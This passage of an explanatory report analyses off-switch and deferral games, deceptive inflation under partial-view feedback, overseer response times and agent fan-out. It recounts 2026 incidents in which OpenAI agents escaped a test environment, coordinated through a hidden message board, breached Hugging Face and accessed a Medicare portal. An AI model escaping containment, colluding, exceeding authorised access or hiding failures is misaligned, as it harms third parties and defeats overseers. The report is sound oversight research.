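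The same reasoning works for any numbers. If the person is rational and knows U, waiting yields the average of max(U, 0), which is at least as high as both alternatives, 0 and the average of U. Waiting is strictly better whenever the agent thinks U could be either positive or negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the rule that free information never makes a decision worse, because the agent learns from the person's answer whether U is above or below zero.

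An agent that is certain about what people want gains nothing by waiting for a person to decide, which makes it hard to correct. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore conclude that designers should keep agents uncertain about this. But an agent whose uncertainty is exaggerated gets little done. In their calculations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had.

The game assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the agent knows. The developer with the disk-space problem doesn't, because she can't tell what the deletion is worth without the name of the machine. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention in a footnote that the robot and the person may have different information, but their example is a person who knows something the robot doesn't. The game leaves out the opposite case, in which the agent has read thousands of lines of output that its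 overseer hasn't.

### When each side knows something different

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) adds this missing case. The game begins with a randomly chosen state, which is everything about the world that affects how good the action is. The agent and the overseer both know the probability of each state. Each then receives an observation, which may reveal only part of the state.

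The agent then acts, waits or switches itself off. If it waits, the overseer approves the action or switches the agent off. Both players receive the same payoff, which depends on the state and on whether the action went ahead. A policy specifies what a player does after each possible observation, and the aim is to find the pair of policies with the highest average payoff.

Their main example is about deleting files. The overseer's computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The agent has obtained code for the job, which is either legacy code that works only on version 1.0 or modern code that works only on version 2.0. Only the agent knows which type it is. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code yields 0, and running it yields these payoffs:

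| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Modern code crashes version 1.0, which is why that combination is so costly. Legacy code on version 2.0 merely fails to delete the files.

If the agent always waits, the overseer learns nothing about the code from its request. On version 1.0 she refuses, because approving is equally likely to yield +3 or −5. On version 2.0 she approves, because approving is equally likely to yield −1 or +5. The average payoff is (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1.

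The pair does better if the agent runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. The overseer still refuses on version 1.0 and approves on version 2.0, and the average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 7/4. No other pair of policies does as well. The gain comes from legacy code on version 1.0, which she would have refused because she couldn't tell it from modern code. Legacy code fails on version 2.0 whether or not the agent asks, since she approves everything there.

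Even a perfectly rational overseer can be better off if an agent with exactly the same goals sometimes acts without asking her. Garber and colleagues call this disabling the off switch, but here it only means running a script that needed no approval.

It's also worth calculating what happens if the overseer knows less or more than in the example. The first and last rows below aren't in the paper, but they follow from its payoff table:

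| What the overseer knows | What the agent does | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the version nor the code type | Runs legacy code; modern code makes no difference | 1/2 |
| The version | Always waits | 1 |
| The version | Runs legacy code, waits on modern code | 7/4 |
| The version and the code type | Always waits | 2 |

An overseer who doesn't know the version can't improve the decision, however carefully she reads the request. She might be a remote overseer whose report leaves out the version, or a user who has never looked it up. Legacy code is worth +1 on average and modern code is worth 0, and her review can't raise either value.

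To get the result in the last row, the agent only has to add one word to the approval request, saying whether the code is "legacy" or "modern". She can then approve exactly the two combinations that work, and the agent has no reason to act without her. In this example, the case for bypassing the overseer depends entirely on the approval request leaving out something the agent knows.

### Who can decide alone

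The top and bottom rows illustrate a general result. Garber and colleagues prove that if one player's observation is redundant, meaning it adds no information about the state to the other player's observation, the better-informed player can make every decision alone without lowering the best average payoff. The agent can therefore always wait if its own observation is redundant, and never needs to wait if the overseer's is.

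A player who knows everything the other knows can work out what the other would have decided and make the same choice or a better one, even if neither knows the full state. For example, a doctor who has read the whole file and examined the patient can decide without a colleague who has read only the file, even if both are missing a test result.

A remote overseer who sees only the agent's trace, the record of its work that it shows her, seems to have no information that the agent lacks, so the agent would never need to ask her.

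But in the game, what the overseer observes includes her own preferences. Even if she learned every fact from the agent, she may be the only one who knows how much she would mind losing last year's orders. The result applies to her only if the agent also knows her preferences well enough, for instance because she has written them down. The owner of a task will probably have some private information, since it includes unstated purposes and unrecorded facts.

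The result also assumes that both players use their information perfectly. A real agent can have the machine's name in its context and still overlook it. An overseer who knows nothing more than the agent may then catch the mistake. The game counts only the knowledge that overseers contribute, so it understates the value of asking them.

### Why better information can mean fewer questions

An agent can always defer to an overseer who knows everything it knows, but it doesn't always defer more as an overseer learns more. Garber and colleagues show this with a second version of the file-deletion game. The computer now runs version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is of type A or B. All six combinations are equally likely, and only the agent knows the code type.

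| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

At first the overseer sees only the first digit of the version. If it is 1, the four possible payoffs average −3/4, so she refuses. If it is 2, she approves. The agent does best by waiting with both types of code, which yields an average payoff of (3 + 3) / 6 = 1.

Now suppose she can see the full version number. She still refuses on 1.0 and approves on 2.0, but she now also approves on 1.1, because an even chance of −2 or +3 is worth taking. The agent's best policy is to run code A without asking and wait only with code B. The average payoff rises to (1 − 2 + 3 + 3 + 3) / 6 = 4/3.

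The agent stops asking about code A because the overseer's answers about it have become less useful. Previously, her refusals prevented a loss of 2 on version 1.1 but also blocked a gain of 1 on version 1.0. With the full version number, she approves on 1.1, which allows the loss, but still refuses on 1.0, which blocks the gain. Her extra knowledge improves her decisions about code B enough to outweigh her worse decisions about code A, and the agent can avoid part of the harm from those worse decisions by not asking about code A.

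If the request named the code type, the person could approve exactly the four combinations with positive payoffs. The average payoff would be 10/6, or 5/3 (a figure that also isn't in the paper), and the agent could go back to always waiting for her decision. The agent asked less often when she was told more about her own side of the problem, but it could safely ask every time if she were told what the agent knew.

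Limited communication can have the same effect. In an example from Garber and colleagues, an agent always waits when it can send no message, waits less often when it can send one of two messages, and can again always wait when it has a message for every case. With their printed numbers, the agent with two messages could do equally well by always waiting if it used the same message for two cases. The following version changes the numbers to remove this tie.

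An agent has chosen one of three clean-up scripts for a customer's machine. The overseer knows which of four customers owns the machine. All twelve combinations of script and customer are equally likely, and not running the script yields 0.

| | Script A | Script B | Script C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer 1 | +4 | −9 | −2 |
| Customer 2 | −9 | +4 | −2 |
| Customer 3 | −9 | −9 | +3 |
| Customer 4 | +9 | +9 | +9 |

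If the request can't show which script it is about, the agent should always wait. The overseer then approves only for customer 4, and the average payoff is 27/12, or 2.25. If the agent ran script C without asking, the average would fall slightly to 26/12, or about 2.17.

Now suppose the request can be red or green. The best plan is to use red for script A and green for script B, and run script C without asking. She approves red requests for customers 1 and 4 and green ones for customers 2 and 4, and the average rises to 34/12, or about 2.83. If the agent also asked about script C, that request would have to share a colour with another script, and the average would be at most 33/12. With a third colour, the agent could ask every time, and the average would rise to 38/12.

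The difference between 34 and 33 is small, but it shows why the agent asks less. With too few labels, each question about script C makes the labels for the other scripts less clear. An approval box that sorts commands into "low risk" and "high risk" might have this problem.

Giving the agent less information doesn't reliably make it ask more, either. In another of the paper's examples, an assistant offers to fix the bugs in a programmer's code, and only the programmer knows whether she is a novice or an expert. If the assistant can tell whether there are few, some or many bugs, it should ask her when there are few or some. If it can't distinguish "some" from "many", it should ask only when there are few. Otherwise it should fix the bugs without asking, because there may be many, in which case fixing everything helps both novices and experts.

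These examples show what can happen but not how often, and Garber and colleagues ask whether such games are common in the real world. In all of these games, more information or communication never lowers the best average payoff, so the fall in deferral is harmful only if deferral has some value that the payoffs leave out, such as keeping the overseer in practice.

But this guarantee fails if the overseer draws no conclusions from being asked. Suppose the agent asks her only when it has already ruled out the harmful version of an action, but she doesn't realise this and judges the action by its average over all cases. She may approve when she knows few details, but a further detail may make the average look bad and lead her to refuse an action that the agent's check had made safe. In the paper's example, this lowers the average payoff from 1/2 to 1/3. Garber and colleagues point out that the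 agent could therefore have an incentive to keep her less informed, even though it shares her goals.

### When a request works as a warning

An overseer who ignores what a request implies can also cause harm by making it pointless for the agent to ask. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) shows this with a warehouse robot.

The robot proposes to grab an item from a top shelf at high speed. The operator knows how much she cares about speed and accidents, but she has no background in robotics and can't read the robot's sensors, which show whether the shelf is sound. The robot lacks information about how she weighs the outcomes. If a bracket has partly collapsed, the grasp topples the stack 70% of the time (−1,000), drops the item 20% of the time (−700) and causes no immediate trouble 10% of the time (0), for an average of −840. If the shelf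 is sound, the usual result is a faster pick, and the average is +430.

Both think at the start that there is a 0.30 chance of a hazard. The operator's expected payoff from the grasp is therefore

0.70 × 430 − 0.30 × 840 = 301 − 252 = +49.

This is positive, so she would let the robot go ahead. The robot then finds that the bracket has collapsed. It could ask her to review the grasp, but asking carries a penalty of 100, for example for lost time. If she treats the request as routine, she will still expect +49 and approve. The robot would lose 100 without changing her decision, so it doesn't ask, and the stack probably falls.

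The robot and the operator want the same thing here. The robot knows about the danger and can ask the operator, who would stop the grasp if she knew too. The failure occurs because she doesn't take the robot's request as evidence of the danger.

Now suppose the operator and the robot both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard. When it asks, she infers that the grasp is worth −840 and stops it. For this operator, the loss in a hazardous case falls from 840 to 100, the penalty for asking.

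Without information about which kind of operator she is, the robot assigns a 50% probability to her wanting the grasp even with a damaged shelf, in which case asking would waste 100. When there is a hazard, asking therefore gains 0.5 × 840 − 100 = 320 on average. Hazards occur 30% of the time, so the arrangement is worth an average of 0.30 × 320 = 96 per grasp.

If Tong ignores what a request implies, she will stop a grasp only when she thinks the chance of a hazard is above 430 / 1,270, or about 0.34. Her estimate is 0.30, just below that threshold, so she would not stop it. If a request is a credible warning, that threshold no longer matters, and the robot should ask about a hazard whenever it thinks the chance that she would want to stop the grasp is above 100 / 840, or about 0.12. How common hazards are affects how much this arrangement is worth, but not whether it is worth having.

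The example assumes that the robot never asks about a sound shelf, but real agents give false alarms. Tong's numbers give an estimate of how many the operator should tolerate. Stopping a hazardous grasp saves 840 and stopping a safe one loses 430, so she should stop the robot when it asks as long as there are fewer than about two false alarms for each real one (840 / 430 is 1.95). If hazards occur in 30% of cases, the robot could ask about more than 80% of sound shelves and she should still stop it each time. If they occur in 1%, it could ask about only 2%.

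Approval fatigue isn't always a mistake, because an overseer who can't tell harmful requests from harmless ones is right to approve them all when harmful ones are rare enough. Urging her to pay attention won't change that unless the requests also contain information that helps her tell them apart. The agent would need to ask less often about harmless actions, or mark the requests it has a particular reason to make.

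Tong applies the same structure to software. A chief executive without technical training supervises a coding agent. The agent finds a fault that will cause occasional login failures when many people use the system at once, and it proposes to rewrite the login system. If she sees the request for approval as another technical formality, she will approve it, so the agent has no reason to ask.

Over repeated rounds, the operator may learn about the hazard from accidents. If the shelf is damaged, 90% of grasps end in a toppled stack or a dropped item, which never happens with a sound shelf, so she will usually learn of the damage after one grasp.

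Learning takes longer when harm is harder to distinguish from bad luck. Suppose that visible trouble followed 20% of hazardous grasps and 10% of safe ones, with the same average payoffs. The average wait before the overseer became suspicious enough to intervene would then be between 4 and 20 grasps, according to Tong's formulas. If a defect gave no visible sign, the overseer couldn't start learning about it this way.

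The robot can also teach her what its requests mean by asking whenever there is a hazard, even if she approves the first time. If she takes the request into account from the next round on, the robot asks one useless question and usually causes one accident, but she stops the later grasps. Tong shows that this can be better than never asking, but does not determine the best policy over many rounds.

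### Training on a partial view

So far we have assumed that the agent wants what the overseer wants. In practice, developers try to train agents to do this, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare samples of a model's behaviour, and training adjusts the model toward what they prefer. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) examines what happens when those people see only part of the behaviour.

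The usual analysis of training on human comparisons assumes that the evaluator sees everything that happened in two samples of an agent's behavior, and that she is more likely to choose the better one when the difference is larger. With enough comparisons, how much she values each possible sample can be inferred from her choices, apart from a constant that doesn't affect which is best. If she sees only part of what happened, she can judge only what she believes happened. Ordinary training still treats her choices as if she had seen everything, so it rewards the agent for how good its work looks to her.

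In the paper's main example, an agent installs graphics software by typing commands. If the installation fails, the agent can leave the error message in the log or send it where nobody will see it. When the evaluator sees no error, she can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or left the system alone.

Suppose that a visible failure is worth −5, a hidden failure is worth −6 because it's harder to repair, and leaving the system alone is worth 0. If the evaluator thinks that a log without errors means a hidden failure only 10% of the time, she will value such a log at −0.6. Training will then prefer the hidden failure to the visible one, although it is worse. (These numbers are invented, but the mechanism is the paper's.)

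Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation: the agent's work looks better than it is, and the agent has widened the gap. They also describe overjustification, in which the agent gives up something of real value to correct an evaluator who would otherwise think too little of its work. An agent might fill the log with details of each success when the evaluator would have preferred a short log. They prove that an agent must show at least one of these faults if training leaves it worse than the best possible agent and what the evaluator sees is determined entirely by what happened.

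This undermines deferral because an agent trained this way may not treat the evaluator's ignorance as a reason to ask her. It may have learned that work she can't see doesn't count toward its rating. The problem particularly affects remote evaluators who grade final reports. A local evaluator might notice that the software is missing, but only if she opens the files before giving her rating.

In theory, an evaluator can avoid the problem without seeing everything. If she knew exactly how the agent tends to behave and reasoned perfectly, her expectations would be right on average, and training would have no systematic error to exploit. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic. Still, it suggests that knowing an agent's habits can partly replace watching its individual actions, which gives the company that built the model an advantage.

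One proposed remedy is to interpret feedback based on what the evaluator could see. If the developer knows what the evaluator believed when she praised a log, it can attribute the praise to the events she believed had happened. In small experiments, this improved the agent's performance. But some of her values may remain impossible to infer from her feedback, and in the worst case the agent could then perform arbitrarily badly.

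Lang and Forré (2025) develop this idea in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. They start from an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watched on video and sometimes praised the hand when it was only in front of the ball. A developer who knew that the evaluators believed the hand had grasped the ball could take the praise as evidence that they value grasping, and train the robot to grasp the ball.

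Writing down a person's beliefs about every possible sequence of events would be unrealistic, so Lang and Forré assume that people think in terms of features, such as "the ball was grasped" or "the table is clean". An evaluator's rating is the sum, over all features, of the value she places on each one multiplied by the degree to which she believes it is present. If the developer knows her beliefs, it can try to infer those values from her ratings.

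Suppose she cares about whether an installation works and whether the log is tidy. If she always believes both are true or both are false, and rates the first case 5 and the second 0, the developer learns only that the two features are worth 5 together. A working installation might be worth 4 and a tidy log 1, or the reverse. The developer could work out what each is worth if she also rated one case in which she believed the installation worked but the log was a mess. More generally, the uncertainty disappears if her beliefs across the cases she rates vary enough to cover every combination of features that can occur.

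But nobody has a complete list of the features that a human evaluator cares about. Lang and Forré show that a developer could use a different list, as long as it can be translated into the evaluator's in a way that fits her beliefs. They suggest adapting large AI models to produce such a list, but leave testing this to later work. A detailed model of what the evaluator fails to notice could also help an agent deceive her.

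### How far the assumptions hold

The deferral games all assume that the agent and the overseer have the same goals. A small error in the agent's idea of those goals can reverse the result. Suppose that legacy code does harm when it fails on version 2.0, so the payoff is −10, but the agent still thinks it is −1. The agent would run legacy code without asking, as before, and expect an average payoff of 7/4. The real average would be (3 − 10 + 5) / 4 = −1/2. If the agent had always waited, the overseer, who knows the real payoff, would have refused every request, and the average would have been 0.

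An agent's calculation that it needn't ask is only as reliable as its knowledge of what people want, and the agent in the original off-switch game is supposed to be uncertain about that. Garber and colleagues acknowledge that the payoffs may not represent everything a person cares about, and that avoiding shutdown to maximise them may therefore be worrying. It is safer for designers to use these results to decide which actions need approval than for the agent to apply them by itself.

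The assumption of a rational overseer is easier to relax. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a person who sometimes makes mistakes but makes fewer when more is at stake. Suppose the developer in the directory example approves the harmless deletion 73% of the time and the harmful one 1%. Waiting then yields about 6.5, still more than the 4 from acting at once. If her decisions are noisier and those rates are 55% and 27%, waiting yields only 3.6, and the agent should go ahead without her.

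They derive a general formula for an agent whose uncertainty about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting is

σ² × S − |μ| × C.

Here S is the average rate at which her chance of approving rises with the value of the action, and C is the chance that she overrules the agent's best guess. The agent should wait if it is uncertain enough and her decisions follow the value of the action closely enough. In the original paper's example, a toddler riding alone in a self-driving car fails this test and shouldn't have an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), which reworks the model, describes the same balance between an agent too sure of itself to accept correction and one too unsure to be useful.

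It also matters which kind of mistake the overseer makes. Suppose the developer approves every harmless deletion but misses six in ten harmful ones, roughly the rate at which programmers in the 36-person experiment missed silent defects. Waiting for her yields 9 − 0.6 × 5 = 6, which is still more than the 4 from acting at once. Even if she approved everything, waiting would do no worse than acting at once. So when an action looks good on average and asking is free, the agent has no reason to bypass an overseer because she misses harmful deletions, but it does have a reason if she refuses more than five in nine harmless ones. When an action looks harmful on average, the agent would otherwise drop it, so asking someone who approves everything could be worse than not asking.

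Asking always has some downside, though. In the file-deletion game, suppose each question lowers the payoff by c and the request names the code type. Asking every time yields 2 − c. Asking only about modern code yields 7/4 − c/2, because half the code is modern. Never asking yields 1/2. The agent should therefore always ask if c is below 0.5, ask only about modern code if c is between 0.5 and 2.5, and never ask if c is higher. The 0.5 threshold is a tenth of the penalty for a crash, so even a fairly small penalty per question can rule out asking every time.

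The hardest assumption to satisfy may be that both players know the game, which means they agree on the possible states and their probabilities, know the payoffs, and follow policies that fit together. If the overseer of the clean-up scripts confused red with green, the average payoff would fall from 2.83 to 0.67, below the 2.25 that the pair could get without colours. A new overseer who takes over mid-shift could easily make this mistake, as could an agent that lost the meaning of the colours in compaction.

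Garber and colleagues prove that finding the best pair of policies is NP-hard even with perfect knowledge of the game, so no known method solves all large cases quickly. People and agents will therefore have to rely on simpler conventions. The best may be those that still work reasonably well when one side forgets them, even if their payoff is slightly lower in theory.

Most of the results concern a single decision in which only the overseer can provide more information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an agent with another source may prefer to disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide. A harmless version is an agent that looks something up before it interrupts anyone. In the file-deletion game, an agent that could check the system version itself would get a payoff of 2 without asking. But it couldn't look up the fact that the finance team had just asked the developer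 to keep the logs.

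## Many agents, few overseers and little time

In most of the deferral games, the agent waits for the overseer's answer, which comes immediately. Real overseers take time to answer, and many agents keep working until somebody stops them.

### A time budget for stepping in

An overseer who steps in has to notice that something needs attention, reorient herself (find out what the agent has been doing, and where) and decide what to do. Her decision then has to take effect. She is in time only if

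noticing + reorienting + deciding + taking effect < time to serious harm.

This sum was made up for this report to compare cases and is not an established model. In practice the stages overlap, and people often go back a stage when something doesn't fit.

Suppose the developer's agent has started deleting files on srv-14 and will reach last year's orders in three minutes. She is writing an email and doesn't look up for two minutes. She needs another minute to work out that the command is running on the production server, ten seconds to decide what to do, and five to stop it. She stops it after three minutes and 15 seconds, when the orders are already gone. A faster stop button could have saved at most five seconds, but showing the machine's name beside the command might have saved most of a minute. For Summer Yue, the slow stage was stopping the agent, because her OpenClaw agent carried on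 despite the messages she sent from her phone.

An agent that waits for approval gives its overseer time to decide, provided that waiting does no harm. Delaying a deletion is usually harmless, but leaving a car stopped in the middle of a junction is not. The overseer also rarely knows how long she has to respond. A good average response time doesn't help much if she usually responds within a minute but takes forty minutes at lunch.

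### How long people need to regain awareness

The most precise measurements come from drivers who have to take over from an automated car. *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies and found that drivers took a little under three seconds on average to respond. But drivers can take the wheel before they understand what is happening on the road.

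Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) measured situation awareness directly in *How Much Time Do Drivers Need to Obtain Situation Awareness?* They showed 34 people animated clips of a three-lane road, each 1 to 20 seconds long. After each clip, the participants placed the other cars on a plan of the road and judged their relative speeds. Their placements stopped improving once the clips lasted about 7 to 12 seconds, but their speed judgements were still improving at 20 seconds. Anticipating where a car will be requires knowing its speed, so projection probably takes longer to recover than perception.

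Regaining control takes even longer. In *Transition to Manual*, a simulator study by Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again, though some of that time may reflect getting used to the feel of the wheel rather than regaining awareness.

A driver can see the road by looking up, but an overseer can't see at a glance what a coding agent did in the last twenty minutes. Studies of interrupted office work are closer to the overseer's situation. Parnin and Rugaber (2011), in *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks*, analysed 10,000 recorded sessions of 86 programmers and found that they started editing again within a minute of an interruption only about a tenth of the time. Iqbal and Horvitz (2007), in *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks*, logged the computer use of 27 people for two weeks. After dealing with an alert, participants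 typically took another 10 to 15 minutes to return to focused work on what they had been doing. They spent some of that time on other things they had opened along the way, so the figure overstates how long they needed to reorient themselves.

These people were returning to their own work, more or less as they had left it. An overseer returns to work that the agent has continued without her, so none of these figures applies directly to her, and she may well need longer. But if reorienting takes minutes, an alert that leaves her three minutes to respond is of little use unless the agent also pauses.

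### How many agents one person can handle

Researchers who studied robots had to work out how many of them one person could run. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich gave a simple formula in 2003, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*. Neglect time is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person needs to get it going properly again. The number of robots that one person can handle, called the fan-out, is

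neglect time / interaction time + 1.

If an agent can work alone for 20 minutes and then needs two minutes of attention, its overseer can attend to ten other agents during those 20 minutes, so the fan-out (the number of agents one person can oversee) is 20 / 2 + 1 = 11. Each agent gets two minutes of attention every 22 minutes, and the overseer has no free time.

Suppose that one interaction in five takes six minutes instead of two, because she has lost track of what that agent was doing. The average interaction rises to 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 6 = 2.8 minutes, and the fan-out falls to 20 / 2.8 + 1, or about 8. If she kept all 11 agents, each would wait for eight minutes in every 31.

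The formula also assumes that the agents take turns. Suppose the times vary at random around averages of 20 and two minutes, as in the standard queueing model for machines that break down. With 11 agents, each one waits more than four minutes on average for the person's attention, even though she is idle about a sixth of the time. With six agents, the average wait falls to about 1.3 minutes, but she is idle nearly half the time. A manager who wants quick answers has to accept that idle time, and may be tempted to fill it by adding more agents.

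Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell revised the formula in 2008 to include such waits, along with the time a vehicle loses because its operator hasn't noticed that it needs her. Adding agents probably increases this lost time, since the operator has more to keep track of.

The formula fails badly when one cause makes many agents need help at once. If all 11 ask for help in the same minute, the last one waits 20 minutes, no matter how rarely each one normally asks.

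### Waymo's staffing and the San Francisco power failure

This happened to Waymo on 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electrical substation contributed to a blackout across a large part of San Francisco and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic, and the company suspended its service.

Waymo explained the role of remote assistance three days later in *Autonomously Navigating the Real World*. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a remote assistant a request to confirm before they cross. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage. The outage caused a spike in these requests, and the resulting backlog delayed some answers and added to the congestion. Waymo's account doesn't show how many of the stopped cars were waiting for an answer.

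Each of these requests was probably easy, because an assistant can tell at a glance that a traffic light is off. Too many arrived at once. If 500 cars send requests at the same moment and 70 assistants need 20 seconds for each answer, the last cars wait 160 seconds. By then, the first cars may be sending requests about the next junction.

Waymo's remedy was to tell the cars about the outage so that they could cross more decisively. This makes sense when hundreds of requests have the same answer, since one person can then decide for the whole fleet. But it also removes a human check when conditions are unusual, and some junctions may differ in important ways, for instance because a police officer is directing traffic.

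In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43. That ratio alone doesn't show that the assistants are overloaded, even though it is about four times a fan-out of 11. They answer requests instead of watching cars, and some of the vehicles will be parked or charging. Their workload depends on how often the cars send requests, how long each answer takes and how many requests arrive at once.

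Waymo also reports more than 400,000 rides a week, or about 34 an hour for each assistant on duty. If every ride produced one request that took 30 seconds, an assistant would be busy for 17 minutes of each hour. If each request took two minutes, an hour's requests would take 68 minutes to handle and the queue would keep growing. These durations are invented, but both are consistent with the ratio of 43 to one. The February figures also don't show how many assistants were on duty in December.

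### The breach of Hugging Face

Robotaxis at least ask for help. In two incidents in 2026, OpenAI's agents took actions nobody had authorised, and people had to discover this by other means.

The better documented of the two began in tests of the agents' skill at computer security. OpenAI ran these tests in an environment that was supposed to be closed off from the internet and from its other systems, with some of its usual safeguards switched off. Agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently because they expected to find material there that would help them with the tests. The technical report that OpenAI published in August 2026 gives this sequence:

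| Date | What the agents did | What people noticed |
|---|---|---|
| By 26 May | Left notes for each other in an internal software store and reached the internet through it | An OpenAI team saw some of this |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the store | An alarm went off at OpenAI, and on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded the store until it failed | Another alarm went off, and OpenAI found the takeover and blocked the known routes |
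| 8 July | Reached the internet again by another route | – |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | – |
| 16 July | – | Hugging Face announced a security incident |
| 17 July | – | OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | Broke into more of OpenAI's own systems | A further alarm went off at OpenAI |
| 20 July | – | OpenAI linked its agents to the breach |

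Hugging Face, the affected site, was the first to notice the breach. OpenAI knew of unusual behaviour by its agents more than six weeks beforehand but didn't connect the agents with the breach until four days after Hugging Face announced it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as several missed warnings.

In June, the alarm went off about a day after the agents had taken over the store, which left responders two weeks before the break-in. They traced the alarm to a security test in which agents were using the store as a message board, but they misunderstood what the activity meant and made the wrong decision as a result. When the store failed in July, according to OpenAI, the existence of the message board was not apparent to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents.

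In Pew's terms, the on-call staff should be judged against the awareness obtainable on 27 June, not the ideal awareness that comes with hindsight. The agents were taking a hacking test, so the staff had reason to expect some hacking. How bad their decision was depends partly on how many similar alarms had turned out to be harmless. The decision to resume security tests on 7 July is harder to defend, because by then OpenAI had found that agents had taken over the store. It had closed the routes it knew about, but the agents found another within a day or so.

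Overseers had much less time once the break-in began. The agents went from running code on one Hugging Face machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. OpenAI made the connection about nine days after that code first ran.

Even then, neither company could have quickly worked out what had happened alone. Hugging Face could see the intrusion but didn't know whose agents were behind it, while OpenAI had records of its agents' actions but hadn't recognised their significance. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face login credentials among files its agents had stored elsewhere and contacted Hugging Face. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked for credentials to be revoked and heard that they already had been. Hugging Face had also found the address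 of OpenAI's software store in its own investigation.

The final stage also took days. OpenAI blocked the test on 20 July and believed by 23 July that it had shut down all work with the family of models mainly responsible. It found and shut down one more version on 29 July.

The number of agents made all this harder to see. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) puts the number at about 1,200 between 7 and 13 July, each in its own closed environment. An overseer who looked at one agent in May might have seen only a short note asking for a missing file, which is hardly alarming. The danger came from the exchange between agents, because a login or technique that one agent found became available to the others. The fan-out formula treats agents as separate jobs, so it does not account for this exchange. The agents also worked quickly,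 and had a general way of cheating on the test within four hours.

Most of this chronology comes from OpenAI. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) offer some outside scrutiny in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR and the third for the safety group Redwood Research, and they spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. But they were studying the agents' behaviour, and OpenAI had limited the scope to 7 to 13 July, so their work does little to check how OpenAI's staff handled the warnings in May and June.

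### The Australian Medicare portal

The developer was the first to notice the second incident, which the affected site missed. OpenAI had given an agent a research question about government spending on medicines, which it was supposed to answer from published statistics. Between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time, the agent got past the restrictions on a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI says it found no evidence of access to patient records.

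Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament:

| Date (Australian time) | Who learned of it | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team | 54 |
| 10 September | Nobody yet: OpenAI's email arrived in an inbox for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff, in a daily sweep of that inbox | 84 |
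| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cyber-security officials | 92 |

This access was over in about an hour, so no overseer who learned of it later could have stopped it. But Services Australia confirmed on 15 September that the weakness in its portal was real, so it had presumably been open for nearly three months to anyone else who found it. OpenAI could have shortened that period by four weeks if it had written as soon as it knew.

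Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October that the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. It had since learned to inform people even with partial information, he said, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). OpenAI doesn't seem to have settled the facts in those four weeks. The email of 10 September reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but the later statement quoted in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) lists credentials among what the model retrieved. Services Australia might have cleared this up sooner, since it knows its own system.

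Kwon also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation would examine why its own systems had failed to detect the breach. People close to a system can evidently miss a breach if nobody is checking the right record.

According to OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company found the June breach only because it reviewed earlier runs after the Hugging Face incident. The Australian government therefore learned of the breach largely because an American company had noticed a separate intrusion in July.

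KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports Kwon's evidence that OpenAI now monitors training runs in real time, with an alarm for unintended use of the internet. But an alarm had gone off on 27 June too. Kwon also said that OpenAI told the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. That is much faster than the earlier 83 days, but it is the time OpenAI took to tell the state, not the time it took to stop the agent.

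Checking past runs is a large job. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), the review now goes back to November 2025. Information Age reports that it covers about 50 petabytes of data and costs more than 500,000 US dollars a day, and that OpenAI has told over 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. The review that found the Medicare breach covered billions of runs. A person who spent ten seconds on each run and worked 2,000 hours a year would need almost 1,400 years to check one billion of them. OpenAI therefore uses its models to help read the runs, so its staff's awareness of what the agents did depends partly on what other AI systems select for them.

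## Reports and displays that help overseers find errors

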